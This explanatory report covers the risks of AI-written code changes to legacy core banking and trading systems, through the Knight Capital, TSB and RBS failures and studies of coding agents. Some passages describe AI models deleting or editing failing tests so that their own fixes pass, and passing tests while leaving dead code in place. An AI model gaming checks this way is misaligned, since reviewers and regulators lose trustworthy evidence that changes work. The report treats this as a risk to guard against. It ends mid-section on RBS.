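# Risks of AI-written changes to critical legacy financial infrastructure

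## Old banking and trading systems, and where AI now changes their code

A core banking system is the software that holds a bank's accounts and balances and posts transactions to them. Many banks still run core banking systems first built in the 1970s and 1980s, largely in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Trading firms have newer systems, but they too depend on code that works every day and that few people fully understand, and they cannot stop trading for a month to study it. Engineers call these legacy systems, meaning old software still in daily use, with little documentation of its original design and most of its authors gone.

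Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write, translate and patch some of this software. An AI-written change is any edit a language model wrote to code, configuration or tests. It counts regardless of who approved it, because approval does not change what the code does when it runs. How much harm such a change can do depends on which part of the system it is in.

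### One card payment and the batch run

When a customer pays $40 for groceries with a debit card and signs for it, the payment takes much the same path as a credit card payment, which IBM's *Examples of mainframe-based networks* traces. The shop's card reader sends the details to the bank that supplied the reader, and from there they go to the card company's mainframe, a large central computer built to handle hundreds of transactions a second. For a debit card, the core banking system at the customer's bank checks the balance, approves the payment and sets the $40 aside with a provisional entry called a memo-post. At this point, the FDIC (the US insurer of bank deposits) explains, the liability has moved but the money has not.

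Signature debit and credit card payments are typically processed in batches at the end of the day, according to *Card-Based Electronic Payments*, a handbook page from the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators. The funds then pass from the customer's bank through the card company to the shop's bank, and the shop usually has them within a few days.

The $40 becomes final in the customer's account during the batch run, a scheduled sequence of programs, usually overnight, that posts payments, interest and fees in bulk. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the process in its *Final Notice* (2014), a penalty decision against the Royal Bank of Scotland group (RBS). Each program in the sequence is called a job, and a tool called a batch scheduler queues the jobs and makes sure they run in the correct order. The day's run is complete when all balances are final. One run may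 contain hundreds or thousands of jobs, according to IBM's *Mainframes working after hours*. Staff back up critical files before and after the run, which has to fit into a batch window, the hours when few customers are online. RBS (2014) reported about 20 million transactions a day across its four brands.

The order in which the jobs run matters as much as what they do. If the job that calculates interest runs before the job that posts the day's salaries, both can finish without reporting an error while thousands of people earn interest on the wrong balance. Banks catch some faults of this sort by checking invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as total debits equalling total credits. These checks can miss other faults. If a $40 payment leaves the customer's account twice and reaches the shop's bank twice, debits still equal credits.

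### One share order

The key program on the trading side is the order router, which decides where to send orders to buy or sell shares. Retail brokers such as E-Trade used to pass many of their customers' orders to Knight Capital, a US trading firm, which sent them on to exchanges, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US securities regulator, gives the best public description of Knight's router, SMARS.

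The customer's order is the "parent". The router looks at how many shares are available at each exchange or other trading venue and sends out smaller "child" orders, perhaps 400 shares to one venue and 350 to another. As the venues report executions, a counter keeps track:

shares still to buy = parent order − sum of shares executed in child orders

The router stops when the result reaches zero. Nothing else in the arithmetic stops it, so a fault in the counter can keep it from stopping when it should.

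As a second safeguard around the router, US rules have since 2011 required brokers with direct access to an exchange to keep automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits. The rules exist because a router can place thousands of orders before anyone opens the log file, whereas a bank that spots a bad batch run at midnight may have some hours to repair it before customers look at their balances. Knight accounted for roughly ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, and SMARS alone for one percent or more.

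### Why these systems are hard to change

For much legacy code, a programmer changing something like an interest calculation has no document that sets out what the code should do, or has one that describes the program as it stood decades ago. Alyona Bulda and Daria Degtiarenko of Exactpro, a firm that tests financial software, point out in *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (2026) that without a formal specification testers lose their "test oracle", the reliable evidence of how a system ought to behave. In practice the old program's behaviour then becomes the specification, mistakes included. If a program rounds half a cent down for accounts opened before 1987, a programmer cannot tell from the code alone whether that is a bug or the term of some forgotten contract.

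Unused code makes old systems even harder to read. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it nine years later. In 2005 engineers moved the share counter that Power Peg relied on, and nobody retested the function. Deleting dead code might break a forgotten caller, but leaving it in place is also risky, because any later change to the live code around it can make it more dangerous without anyone noticing.

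Legacy programs also depend on one another. When RBS's batch scheduler failed in 2012, the FCA counted 635 systems that the failure potentially affected, 75 of them connected with payments. RBS-brand accounts had a separate scheduler but still suffered because they needed timely information from the sister banks NatWest and Ulster Bank. Many such links do not appear in the code as one program calling another. For example, one job may write a file that another job reads three hours later. Automated tools that analyse code without running it tend to miss this sort of dependency, which Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) identifies as what makes changing COBOL risky.

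The people who held the missing knowledge are retiring or dead. *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), a Reuters story carried by Firstpost, reported that banks were already short of people who knew the old systems. *Can AI fix Wall Street's 'spaghetti code' crisis?* (Weiss, 2023) profiled Bill Hinshaw, then 82, who ran a remote team of some 600 ageing COBOL engineers from his home office in Texas. One emergency call in 2021 came from a welding supplier whose only COBOL expert had died just before its software crashed.

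### The usual path of a change

Regulated firms do not let programmers edit live systems directly. FFIEC's *Maintenance*, a handbook for US examiners, called for firms to record a baseline version of each system and to have every departure from it approved, documented and announced. In August 2024, regulators replaced that handbook with a booklet on development, acquisition and maintenance, announced in NCUA's *Financial regulators update examiner guidance* (2024). Examiners still assess change management.

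The path itself varies from firm to firm but commonly runs like this:

1. A programmer writes the change against the recorded baseline.
2. A second programmer reviews it, reading the altered lines and asking what else uses them.
3. Testers run it on a copy of the system, with made-up or disguised customer data.
4. A change approval board, a committee that must agree before a change goes into live use, looks at the test results, the timing and the plan for undoing the change.
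5. Operators release it, often at a weekend, and watch.
6. If something goes wrong they perform a rollback, returning the live system to the version and data it had before the change. British banks also say "back out".

Rolling back a change is harder in a core banking system than on a web page, because the new version may already have posted a night's transactions by the time anyone notices a fault. Reinstalling the old program does not undo those postings, and the old program may be unable to read records that the new one wrote. Not all firms follow every step of the release process, either. Knight, for example, had no written procedures for releasing code to SMARS and did not require a second technician to check a release.

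Steps 2 to 4 depend on people reading, and a language model speeds up step 1. A team that used to write 2,000 lines a week and now receives 10,000 must spend five times as many hours reading or a fifth as much time on each line, unless another check replaces some of the reading.

### Four kinds of AI-written change

A patch is a change made to fix a fault or security flaw in software already in use. It is usually short, which makes it look safe, and often urgent, which reduces testing. The problems it causes tend to appear outside the lines it changes. For example, another program may have compensated for the original fault for twenty years, and will keep doing so after the fault is fixed. A patch can also prevent a return to the earlier version. RBS staff had tested how to back out Version 2 of their scheduler in 2012, but the version they installed was 2A, which included a patch and was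 incompatible with its predecessor.

Translation moves a program from one language to another, typically from COBOL to Java, and should leave its behaviour unchanged. Any difference is therefore a danger, whether in rounding, the order of records, or how the program treats an empty field. Mechanical translation software has existed for decades. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Weiss that the older tools turn spaghetti COBOL into spaghetti Java, and the pitch for language models is that they produce readable code. Readable code is easier to review, but it may also make a subtle error look more convincing.

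A new feature is meant to change behaviour, so comparing old results with new ones cannot show whether the change is right. Someone has to know what the feature should do. New features can also conflict with existing code. The change that ruined Knight let customers join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and its code reused a flag, an on-off marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. An AI model working only from the current source files cannot detect that a flag has an older meaning on a server nobody updated.

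AI-generated tests and configuration carry risks even though they look like the most harmless kinds of change. If a model writes a test based on what the code returns today, any bug in that output will pass the test. If the same model fixes a program and also changes the failing test, the test is no longer independent evidence that the fix works. Configuration can change a system's behavior as much as code can. For example, changing one line in a scheduler's job list can make the interest job run before the salary job. Firms that review code strictly but approve configuration with little scrutiny can miss such errors.

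The categories overlap in practice, because a single request to a coding assistant can return a patch, two new tests and an edited settings file. Reviewers do better to classify each part than the request as a whole.

### How far banks and trading firms had got by 2026

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has the broadest figures. It surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (newer, technology-led companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. Software development was the most mature use of AI in the sample. 42% of firms had fully deployed AI for it, and another 33% had it in pilot or development. The combined share was 84% among fintechs and 72% among traditional institutions.

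These numbers are probably somewhat high for the industry as a whole. Firms volunteered to take part, so enthusiasts were more likely to answer, and the answers are self-reported. The sample also leans towards small companies. Only 19 respondents had more than 50,000 employees, and most people would expect to find the most COBOL at the largest, oldest banks. "Software development" covers mobile apps as well as interest calculations. The survey is good evidence that most of these firms use models to help write some of their code, but it doesn't measure how much of that code reaches a core banking system or an order router.

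The Cambridge researchers write that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make traditional manual reviews "increasingly ineffective". Among traditional institutions, 60% named loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", the gradual loss of the ability to run a process by hand, as a top risk, compared with 42% of regulators. The banks' greater concern makes sense because they have already lost COBOL knowledge.

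Bulda and Degtiarenko cite a 2026 survey of 200 technology leaders by CloudBees, a company that sells tools for delivering software. In the survey, 57% said their main bottleneck was reviewing, testing and deploying code, while 35% said it was writing it. Although 92% said they were confident in AI-generated code, 81% had seen more problems in live systems linked to it. CloudBees and Exactpro both earn money from the steps they call the bottleneck, and not all respondents worked in finance. The 81% figure also doesn't show how many more problems there were or how serious they were. Still, the direction of these results is what one would expect when writing code gets faster but reviewing, testing and deploying it do not.

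### The COBOL announcement of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic published a short article on COBOL. The company argues that understanding old code has cost more than rewriting it, and that Claude Code, its AI programming tool, can do most of that work by tracing which programs call which, following data through files, and describing processes nobody remembers building. It says teams could then modernise "in quarters instead of years". People would still decide, among other things, which components to move first and whether the tests the model designs are sufficient. Anthropic recommends changing one component at a time and running the old and new code side by side. The article does not name any bank or report measurements from any migration.

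IBM sells the mainframes that much COBOL runs on, along with related consulting. Its shares fell 13.2% that day, the most in a day since 18 October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). They were down 27% for February, on course for their worst month since at least 1968, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*.

IBM answered that new AI tools do not change "the fundamental engineering challenge of running mission-critical workloads at scale". ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* also reports IBM's argument that moving code cannot replicate decades of integration between hardware and software. IBM has an obvious interest in that view, but mainframe engineers with less at stake made a similar point. In IT Brew's *Can COBOL'ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026),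 one called the code "the starting point, not the destination", since someone must also work out how the application recovers, scales and encrypts its data.

IBM's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so its fall is not evidence either way on whether a model can translate a bank's ledger correctly. IBM had been selling AI translation from COBOL to Java since 2023, claiming speed-ups of up to ten times. The announcement did increase the pressure on banks. Technology chiefs who had put off modernisation because of its cost now had to explain to their boards why it was still so expensive.

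### How much COBOL there is

Nobody knows how many lines of COBOL are still in use. Weiss cites the software company OpenText for a range of 220 billion to 800 billion, which is wide enough to call for caution. The low end matches a 2017 Reuters estimate, which The Stack cited alongside the newer figure when the newer one came out. The high end comes from a survey of 1,104 people that Micro Focus, a seller of COBOL tools that OpenText later bought, commissioned from the research firm Vanson Bourne. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) reports that earlier estimates rested on data from the mid-1990s and that Micro Focus saw a chance to "own" the subject with a new number.

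*How much COBOL is really out there?* (2024), Micro Focus's slides on the survey, describes the method. Analysts took respondents' guesses about their own organisations, weighted them by how confident each respondent felt, and scaled the result using Micro Focus's own estimates of each market's size. This gave a total of 775 to 850 billion lines. Any error in the market estimates would carry over into that total.

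The claim that 95% of US cash machine transactions depend on COBOL, which Anthropic repeated in 2026, has a similar origin. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* traces it to companies that keep COBOL systems running. These global figures matter little to a bank deciding about its own code, because it can count its own lines. They matter more when a vendor or journalist uses them to show how urgent the problem is.

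### The case against leaving old systems alone

There is a reasonable case for leaving old systems alone, because a program that has posted correct balances every night for forty years has a record of reliability that no new program has. Replacement is also expensive. According to Weiss, Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and almost $750 million replacing its core banking system.

But a bank cannot really leave its systems unchanged, because interest rates, tax rules and products change and the programs have to follow. Michael Abbott, who leads Accenture's banking practice, told Weiss that a bank with tangled code may need nine to twelve months to launch a product change that a modern system could deliver in weeks. The supporting software also ages. RBS upgraded its scheduler in 2012 because the old version could no longer get sufficient support. Without the upgrade, the bank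 would have run its nightly batch on a tool with little help available when it failed. Each year of waiting also leaves fewer people able to check a change, whether a person or an AI writes it.

Security has become a stronger reason to change old code in 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points to Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos model as a sign that coming models will be very good at exploiting software flaws. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes Mythos as often better than humans at hacking. Old code used to have some protection because few attackers could read COBOL. But a model that can map a bank's programs for its engineers can also map them for a thief who has obtained a copy. Many banks therefore need to fix known flaws sooner than their change calendars allow.

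It is less clear how much of this a language model can relieve. Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* reports on the work of Edward Anderson Jr., a business professor who interviewed dozens of programmers with two colleagues. He thinks AI makes programmers more productive but tends to create more technical debt (shortcuts that someone must fix later) per line than experienced engineers do, partly because it learned from code full of such shortcuts. He recommends setting aside more time for cleanup, which uses some of the hours the tool saved. A bank can start with the mapping and documenting in Anthropic's offer, which change no live code, and have its remaining COBOL engineers correct the results before they leave.

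## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading loss caused by old code left in place

On 1 August 2012, a function that Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier began sending orders to the stock market. It ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Most of the reliable public facts come from the SEC's settlement order of 16 October 2013, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The case, which ended in a $12 million penalty, was the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

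### How the fault built up

Power Peg was one of the ways SMARS, Knight's order router, could handle an order. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a self-described second- or third-hand account that draws on former employees, describes it as a tool for keeping an order open at a fixed price. Each time someone traded against the order, SMARS renewed it, until the total reached a set number of shares. The SEC does not explain Power Peg's purpose but confirms that it relied on a share counter to stop once a customer's order was complete.

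In 2005, two years after Knight abandoned Power Peg, engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for another application. Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer had a working count. Nobody noticed because nothing called Power Peg. According to the insiders, its tests began to fail during this work, and engineers deleted them because the function was out of use. The SEC does not mention deleted tests, and the two accounts disagree elsewhere (the insiders give SMARS ten servers, the SEC eight), so this detail is uncertain. If it is true, the failing tests were a warning that Knight discarded for a reason most teams would have found sensible.

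The 2012 change, written for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, was meant to replace Power Peg, an abandoned feature, and reused its flag. According to the insiders, an engineer did this because the field that carried the flags had no room for another. Every server had to be updated, because setting the flag to "yes" ran the new code on an updated server and Power Peg on an old one.

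From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake because customers' orders for the programme, which would set the flag, did not start until 1 August. Google Cloud had a similar problem in June 2025. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company's explanation that a policy change with blank fields triggered code that had not been run during its rollout, and the programs crashed repeatedly. Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the bug in staging, so flags are a useful precaution if each keeps a single meaning.

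### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 a.m., some programme orders for pre-market trading reached SMARS, and an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the programme's orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Suppose a customer ordered 1,000 shares and the router bought them in lots of 100. A working router subtracts each execution from the quantity still to buy and stops after ten, when that quantity reaches zero. The eighth server did not subtract executions, so it kept buying as if it still had all 1,000 shares to buy, however many it had already bought. Another part of Knight's systems had detected that the customers'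 orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 executions per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the example of Wizzard Software, which rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

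The unwanted trades landed in Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, executions that its systems could not match to an open customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. At the average pace of the morning, the fault would have used up the limit in about one second. Senior staff saw a large position building at the open, but their monitoring tool, PMON, gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high. Because the 33 Account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

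SMARS kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set and the older code on those servers also contained Power Peg. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a web operations engineer's critique of the SEC's order, points out that going back to the last working version is a normal first response. But the old version had worked the day before only because no orders were arriving with the flag set. To make it safe again, Knight would also have had to stop the flagged orders.

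Knight first put the loss at about $440 million. In a 9 August filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm disclosed "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue. By then it had raised $400 million from investors by selling preferred stock convertible into shares equal to about 73% of those outstanding. The $461.1 million loss that Knight later reported with its third-quarter results includes related costs that came after the first estimate.

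### Which controls would have broken the chain

Kitchen Soap's main complaint is that the SEC lists what Knight failed to do without explaining why its choices made sense to the people making them. This is a fair criticism of any list of missing controls, since hindsight makes them all look obvious. But Knight did have one clear hint. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out automated quotes based on it on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

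Either of two coding rules, deleting unused code or never reusing a flag, would have prevented the loss. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have left the flag with no old code to switch on. Choosing a new flag in 2012 would also have worked, because the old code on the eighth server would not have connected it to Power Peg. The rule against reusing flags is easier to enforce, since a program can compare each change with a list of retired names, whereas deleting old code safely requires finding everything that might still call it.

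The SEC says that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken count. In 2012, testing the new code alone would not have found the problem, because that code was correct. Finding it would have required the less obvious test of sending the new kind of order to the old version of the router, in case a server kept running that version for a while.

The release needed a check that all eight servers held the same code. The SEC suggests a review by a second technician. Kitchen Soap questions whether such a review guarantees safety, and it doesn't, but comparing the code on the servers needs no judgement, so a short program can do it every morning before the market opens. The program should be separate from the installation tool because, according to insiders, the installation script could not reach one server, skipped it and reported success.

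Limits on orders and exposure would have helped regardless of what caused the malfunction. The SEC names a control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and an automatic stop tied to the firm's total exposure. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It also had a price cap, but this did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Its 2011 compliance review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

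A hard stop at $2 million might have been impractical, because an account that collects unmatched trades from a firm this size could pass that figure on an ordinary busy day. A $200 million limit would still have stopped SMARS in under a minute and a half at the morning's average pace. The loss would have been about $14 million if it had stayed in proportion to the positions.

Sending the 97 e-mails to people expected to act on them would have given Knight almost an hour and a half to respond before the market opened. After the open, Knight needed a rule about when to disconnect SMARS from the market. Kitchen Soap doubts that anyone can write down in advance how to diagnose a failure, which is probably right, but disconnecting a router does not require a diagnosis.

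### What would an AI author have changed?

AI played no part in Knight's failure. Any claim about what a code-writing model would have done at each step is an inference from the SEC's findings and from recent experiments with coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code on their own.

An AI model asked to retire Power Peg in 2003 might well have left it in place. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches by five models with the developers' own fixes for the same problems. In 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests, the model had kept code that the developer removed and put a condition around it, which is roughly how Power Peg remained in Knight's system. Ordinary tests rarely detect this. On 34 tasks chosen because they involved a lot of deletion, 63.2% of attempts by four newer models passed the original tests, but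 only 41.9% also passed a check that the old code was gone. Keeping the old code can be a legitimate repair, so not every attempt that failed the check was wrong.

Agents do better when their only task is deletion and they have the right information. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes agents that remove out-of-date flags, and the code behind them, at the delivery company DoorDash. Engineers accepted 45 of 50 removals, 14 of them after minor revision, and saw no bugs. Each removal took an average of 14 minutes and cost $4.79, compared with an internal estimate of one to two hours by hand. In the five failures, the agents left some code behind where a chain of calls ran through several files. The agents needed more than the source code, so they looked up each flag's live setting, and an engineer confirmed it. Fifty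 flags in one company's fairly modern code are weak evidence about a bank's COBOL, but the low price makes it harder to argue that cleaning up old flags is too expensive.

The 2005 move is harder to judge. A model with access to all the code could have listed everything that used the counting function in a few minutes, but it is less certain that it would have updated them all. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large restructuring tasks, two models that are no longer the newest often edited the central files correctly but left other callers, configuration and test data unchanged. A model told to make all the tests pass might also have deleted Power Peg's failing tests, as the insiders say Knight's engineers did.

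Two studies differ on how often AI agents leave such mistakes in place. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the agent's earlier work. Agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains. Much of that drop is expected, since twenty independent requests at 95% each would all succeed only about 36% of the time. More relevant here, agents rarely repaired their earlier mistakes, and requests built on broken code failed about twice as often as those built on sound code. In *Everything but the Software*, which cites Knight as a case of inherited faults, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) found much less decay. Only one of their 315 agent runs ended with earlier behaviour still broken. Their software was a small package with ten features, and they think that fixed tests and rollback probably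 helped, protections that Knight did not have around Power Peg.

The 2012 code worked correctly on the seven servers that received it, so a better author could have improved only the choice of flag. The missed server, the unconnected limit, the unread e-mails and the lack of a rule for disconnecting had nothing to do with who wrote the code, but such failures are related to how much code a firm releases. Suppose technicians miss one server copy in a thousand. With eight servers and ten releases a year, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 8%. With a hundred releases it is 55%. A firm that uses AI to write changes ten times as fast without changing its release process takes on that higher risk, even if every change is correct.

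An AI model might have helped most during the incident. By scanning staff e-mail that morning, it could have found, well before the market opened, 97 messages naming a function that Knight had abandoned in 2003. But if staff had asked it at 9:45 how to stop the losses, it might also have suggested reinstalling the previous version, unless it had information showing that orders were still arriving with the flag set.

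## TSB, 2018, and RBS, 2012: failed changes to core banking systems

Knight's engineers increased the firm's losses by reverting to an earlier version of their software, and two British banking groups also had trouble reversing changes, on a larger scale. In June 2012, staff at RBS withdrew an upgrade to the software that set the order of jobs in the nightly batch run, and some customers saw wrong balances for up to 20 days. In April 2018, TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved most of its operations to a new platform over one weekend and could not return to the old one.

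### TSB's new platform and its late tests

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer systems, under a contract that could run until July 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to Sabadell's core banking system, Proteo. According to the FCA's final notice of December 2022, Sabadell had already moved seven banks to Proteo, but TSB needed a British version, Proteo4UK. Only 69 of its 221 applications already existed in Proteo. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, designed and built Proteo4UK to a schedule that planners had worked out backwards from a deadline of late 2017.

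The schedule put the tests largely in sequence. Functional tests would check that each service, such as making a payment, worked correctly. Non-functional tests would then check how the system behaved in use, such as how many customers could log in at once. The functional tests fell behind, and in September 2017 TSB abandoned its November migration date. Nine days later, before it had a new plan, it announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. That month, an outside consultancy calculated that passing all the user tests would take 33 weeks at the current rate, or 23 weeks if TSB cut them to 38,848. The new plan kept 39,278 tests and allowed until the end of December for most of them, but they finished in April.

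To keep to its dates, TSB ran the test phases in parallel. This meant that a fix made during one test could invalidate the result of another. For example, a change to the payments code might break overdrafts that had already passed. TSB had planned a regression phase to repeat tests that had already passed, but it ran out of time and relied on repeats within other tests. Testing ended on 17 April 2018, the day before the board met to decide whether to go ahead. Eight functions that TSB classed as essential still had to pass a test or get a workaround. The bank's own risk reviewers had agreed not to raise new actions after 8 April, because executives did not want to distract staff from the migration.

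A code-writing model could have shortened part of the delay, because testers were waiting for unfinished functions and slow fixes. In March 2017 TSB's board heard that genuine defects caused only 18% of failed user tests, and that most of the others failed because a function was incomplete. But the testers also lacked a stable system to test on, and faster coding would not have provided one. Many quick fixes in April would have made more of the earlier test results out of date.

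### The migration weekend

TSB (2019), in a statement on its website, says that it transferred every account "to the penny". The failure was in the services that let customers reach their money. Internet banking and the mobile app were live by 6.45 p.m. on Sunday 22 April, and at 7 p.m. TSB took them down because about 40 customers had reported seeing other people's finances. It later found that 440 customers had this problem.

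On the Monday, about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of the payments attempted there failed. Customers telephoned instead. TSB had planned for up to 50% more calls, but a configuration fault left it with about a quarter of its telephone lines. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Other customers went to branches, where the counter software was crashing.

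TSB did not return to normal service until 10 December 2018, more than seven months after the migration. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA fined it £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, fined it another £18.9 million. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online and puts the bank's total bill at £330 million.

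### What the load test could not find

TSB's new platform ran in two data centres in different places, each able to serve all customers if the other failed. In an "active-active" arrangement, both centres serve live customers, and a device called a global load balancer assigns each new session to one of them. Everything the customer does in that session must then go to the same centre, because only that centre has a record of the login.

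After the migration, a faulty setting routed requests for the security program, which checks who a customer is, back through the global load balancer, which sometimes passed them to the other data centre. That centre had no record of the login, so the customer saw a message such as "your session has expired". Another wrong setting made the problem worse by making the two centres share every customer's security token in real time.

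A load test runs a system with as many simulated users as are expected in live use, since a service that works for one customer may fail for thousands. TSB had planned to run this test with both data centres active. But it had no separate copy of the live system, and some services, including cash machines, were already running on the new platform, so a full test would have put the cash machines out of action for three to four hours. On 28 February 2018 TSB's testing forum accepted this outage. SABIS later proposed testing only one centre, and TSB agreed informally, without a written record.

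A test in one centre could not reveal the fault, which lay in the traffic between the centres. The reasoning behind the test was that if half the equipment could carry the expected number of customers, all of it could. That is a fair argument about capacity, but it does not cover traffic between centres. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one request in ten goes to the wrong centre and fails, and that a customer's visit takes ten requests. Only about 35% of visits (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) would finish without an error. In a test on a single centre, every visit would succeed, however many users the testers simulated.

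The FCA thinks the full test would probably have revealed the fault, while the PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the configuration problems. Both regulators criticise how TSB made the decision, which never reached the committees responsible for it. The test report of 17 April mentioned the single data centre, but as a reason to expect better performance in live use.

Other weaknesses made the load tests less reliable than they appeared. TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report* says that when internet banking failed to reach its original target load, the bank lowered the target. Trials with real customers were small, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees covered about 0.03% of the customers who would arrive on the Sunday. IBM, which TSB called in after the migration, also found that performance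 testing had not shown that the system had enough capacity, though Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* quotes TSB cautioning that IBM wrote this after three days' work.

Load testing remains one of the better controls for AI-written changes because it does not depend on anyone reading the code, but it needs an environment to run in. TSB struggled to find free test slots for a single migration. A bank that receives ten times as many changes will need a copy of its live system, including both data centres, that testers can overload at any time.

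### No way back

TSB considered moving customers in stages but decided against it because doing so between two providers' systems was difficult and expensive, it believed Lloyds would resist, and customers with several products would no longer have seen them all in one place. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*, Slaughter and May accepted that a single move is the quickest, cheapest and simplest method, but objected that the board never saw a full range of alternatives. IBM described another bank's migration, in which the team made several trial moves, reversed them and fixed the problems they found, then opened the new platform to staff and small groups of customers first.

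The contract with Lloyds offered TSB one other fallback, a copy of the old platform run by another company. TSB gave up this option when it served notice on Lloyds on 12 April, five days before testing ended. Once the data had moved, there was very little time to stop the old platform from being disabled, and the FCA describes a return to it as "essentially impossible". TSB's directors had recorded their worry about being left without a working system as early as December 2015.

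When a bank can't roll back a change, it has to rely more on tests, and it needs a plan for operating with a broken system. TSB's incident handbooks covered the first 48 hours, and its practice exercises assumed that staff would fix any problem within a few days. If Lloyds had agreed, TSB could have paid to keep the Lloyds platform ready for some weeks and copy each new transaction back to it, but it would have had to plan for this from the start. The last test result should also arrive before the point of no return, but at TSB it arrived after.

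### The dispute over defects

When TSB published the Slaughter and May report in November 2019, its board said it disagreed with parts of it. Slaughter and May had concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. TSB put more weight on the data centres, which had inconsistent settings although the specification called for identical ones. It also pointed to nine successful rehearsals and early launches, and to written assurances from suppliers.

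Slaughter and May and TSB disagreed most sharply about how many faults TSB had carried into the migration. Tech Monitor reports that the law firm counted 5,359 open defects on 10 April 2018, including 840 in the two most serious classes, and 4,424 when the system went live. TSB's own count was 4,396, but it said that only 98 of these applied to the migration programme. The law firm replied that TSB had wrongly excluded whole categories of defects. The firm had also waited about ten weeks for what TSB called the complete data from the defect-tracking system.

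An outsider can't easily judge who was right about the 98, because that depends on whether each exclusion was fair. The FCA does not settle the question, since it made only limited use of the review and does not rely on either count. It does say that the bank went live before the platform was ready, which is closer to Slaughter and May's position than to TSB's.

Neither figure can have included the fault in the data centres, because by TSB's account nobody found it before the migration. A defect count covers only what has been tested, and TSB had not tested both centres together. The argument is still useful to banks that will soon have AI tools opening and closing thousands of defects. These banks should write down which defects count against a release before they know the total.

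### RBS: an upgrade that would not come out

The 2012 fault was in the batch scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank, two banks in the RBS group. On Sunday 17 June a team installed a new version. During Monday night's run the mainframe used more of its capacity than usual, and several batches failed. Staff restarted them by hand and finished the night's work. On Tuesday the team decided to remove the upgrade.

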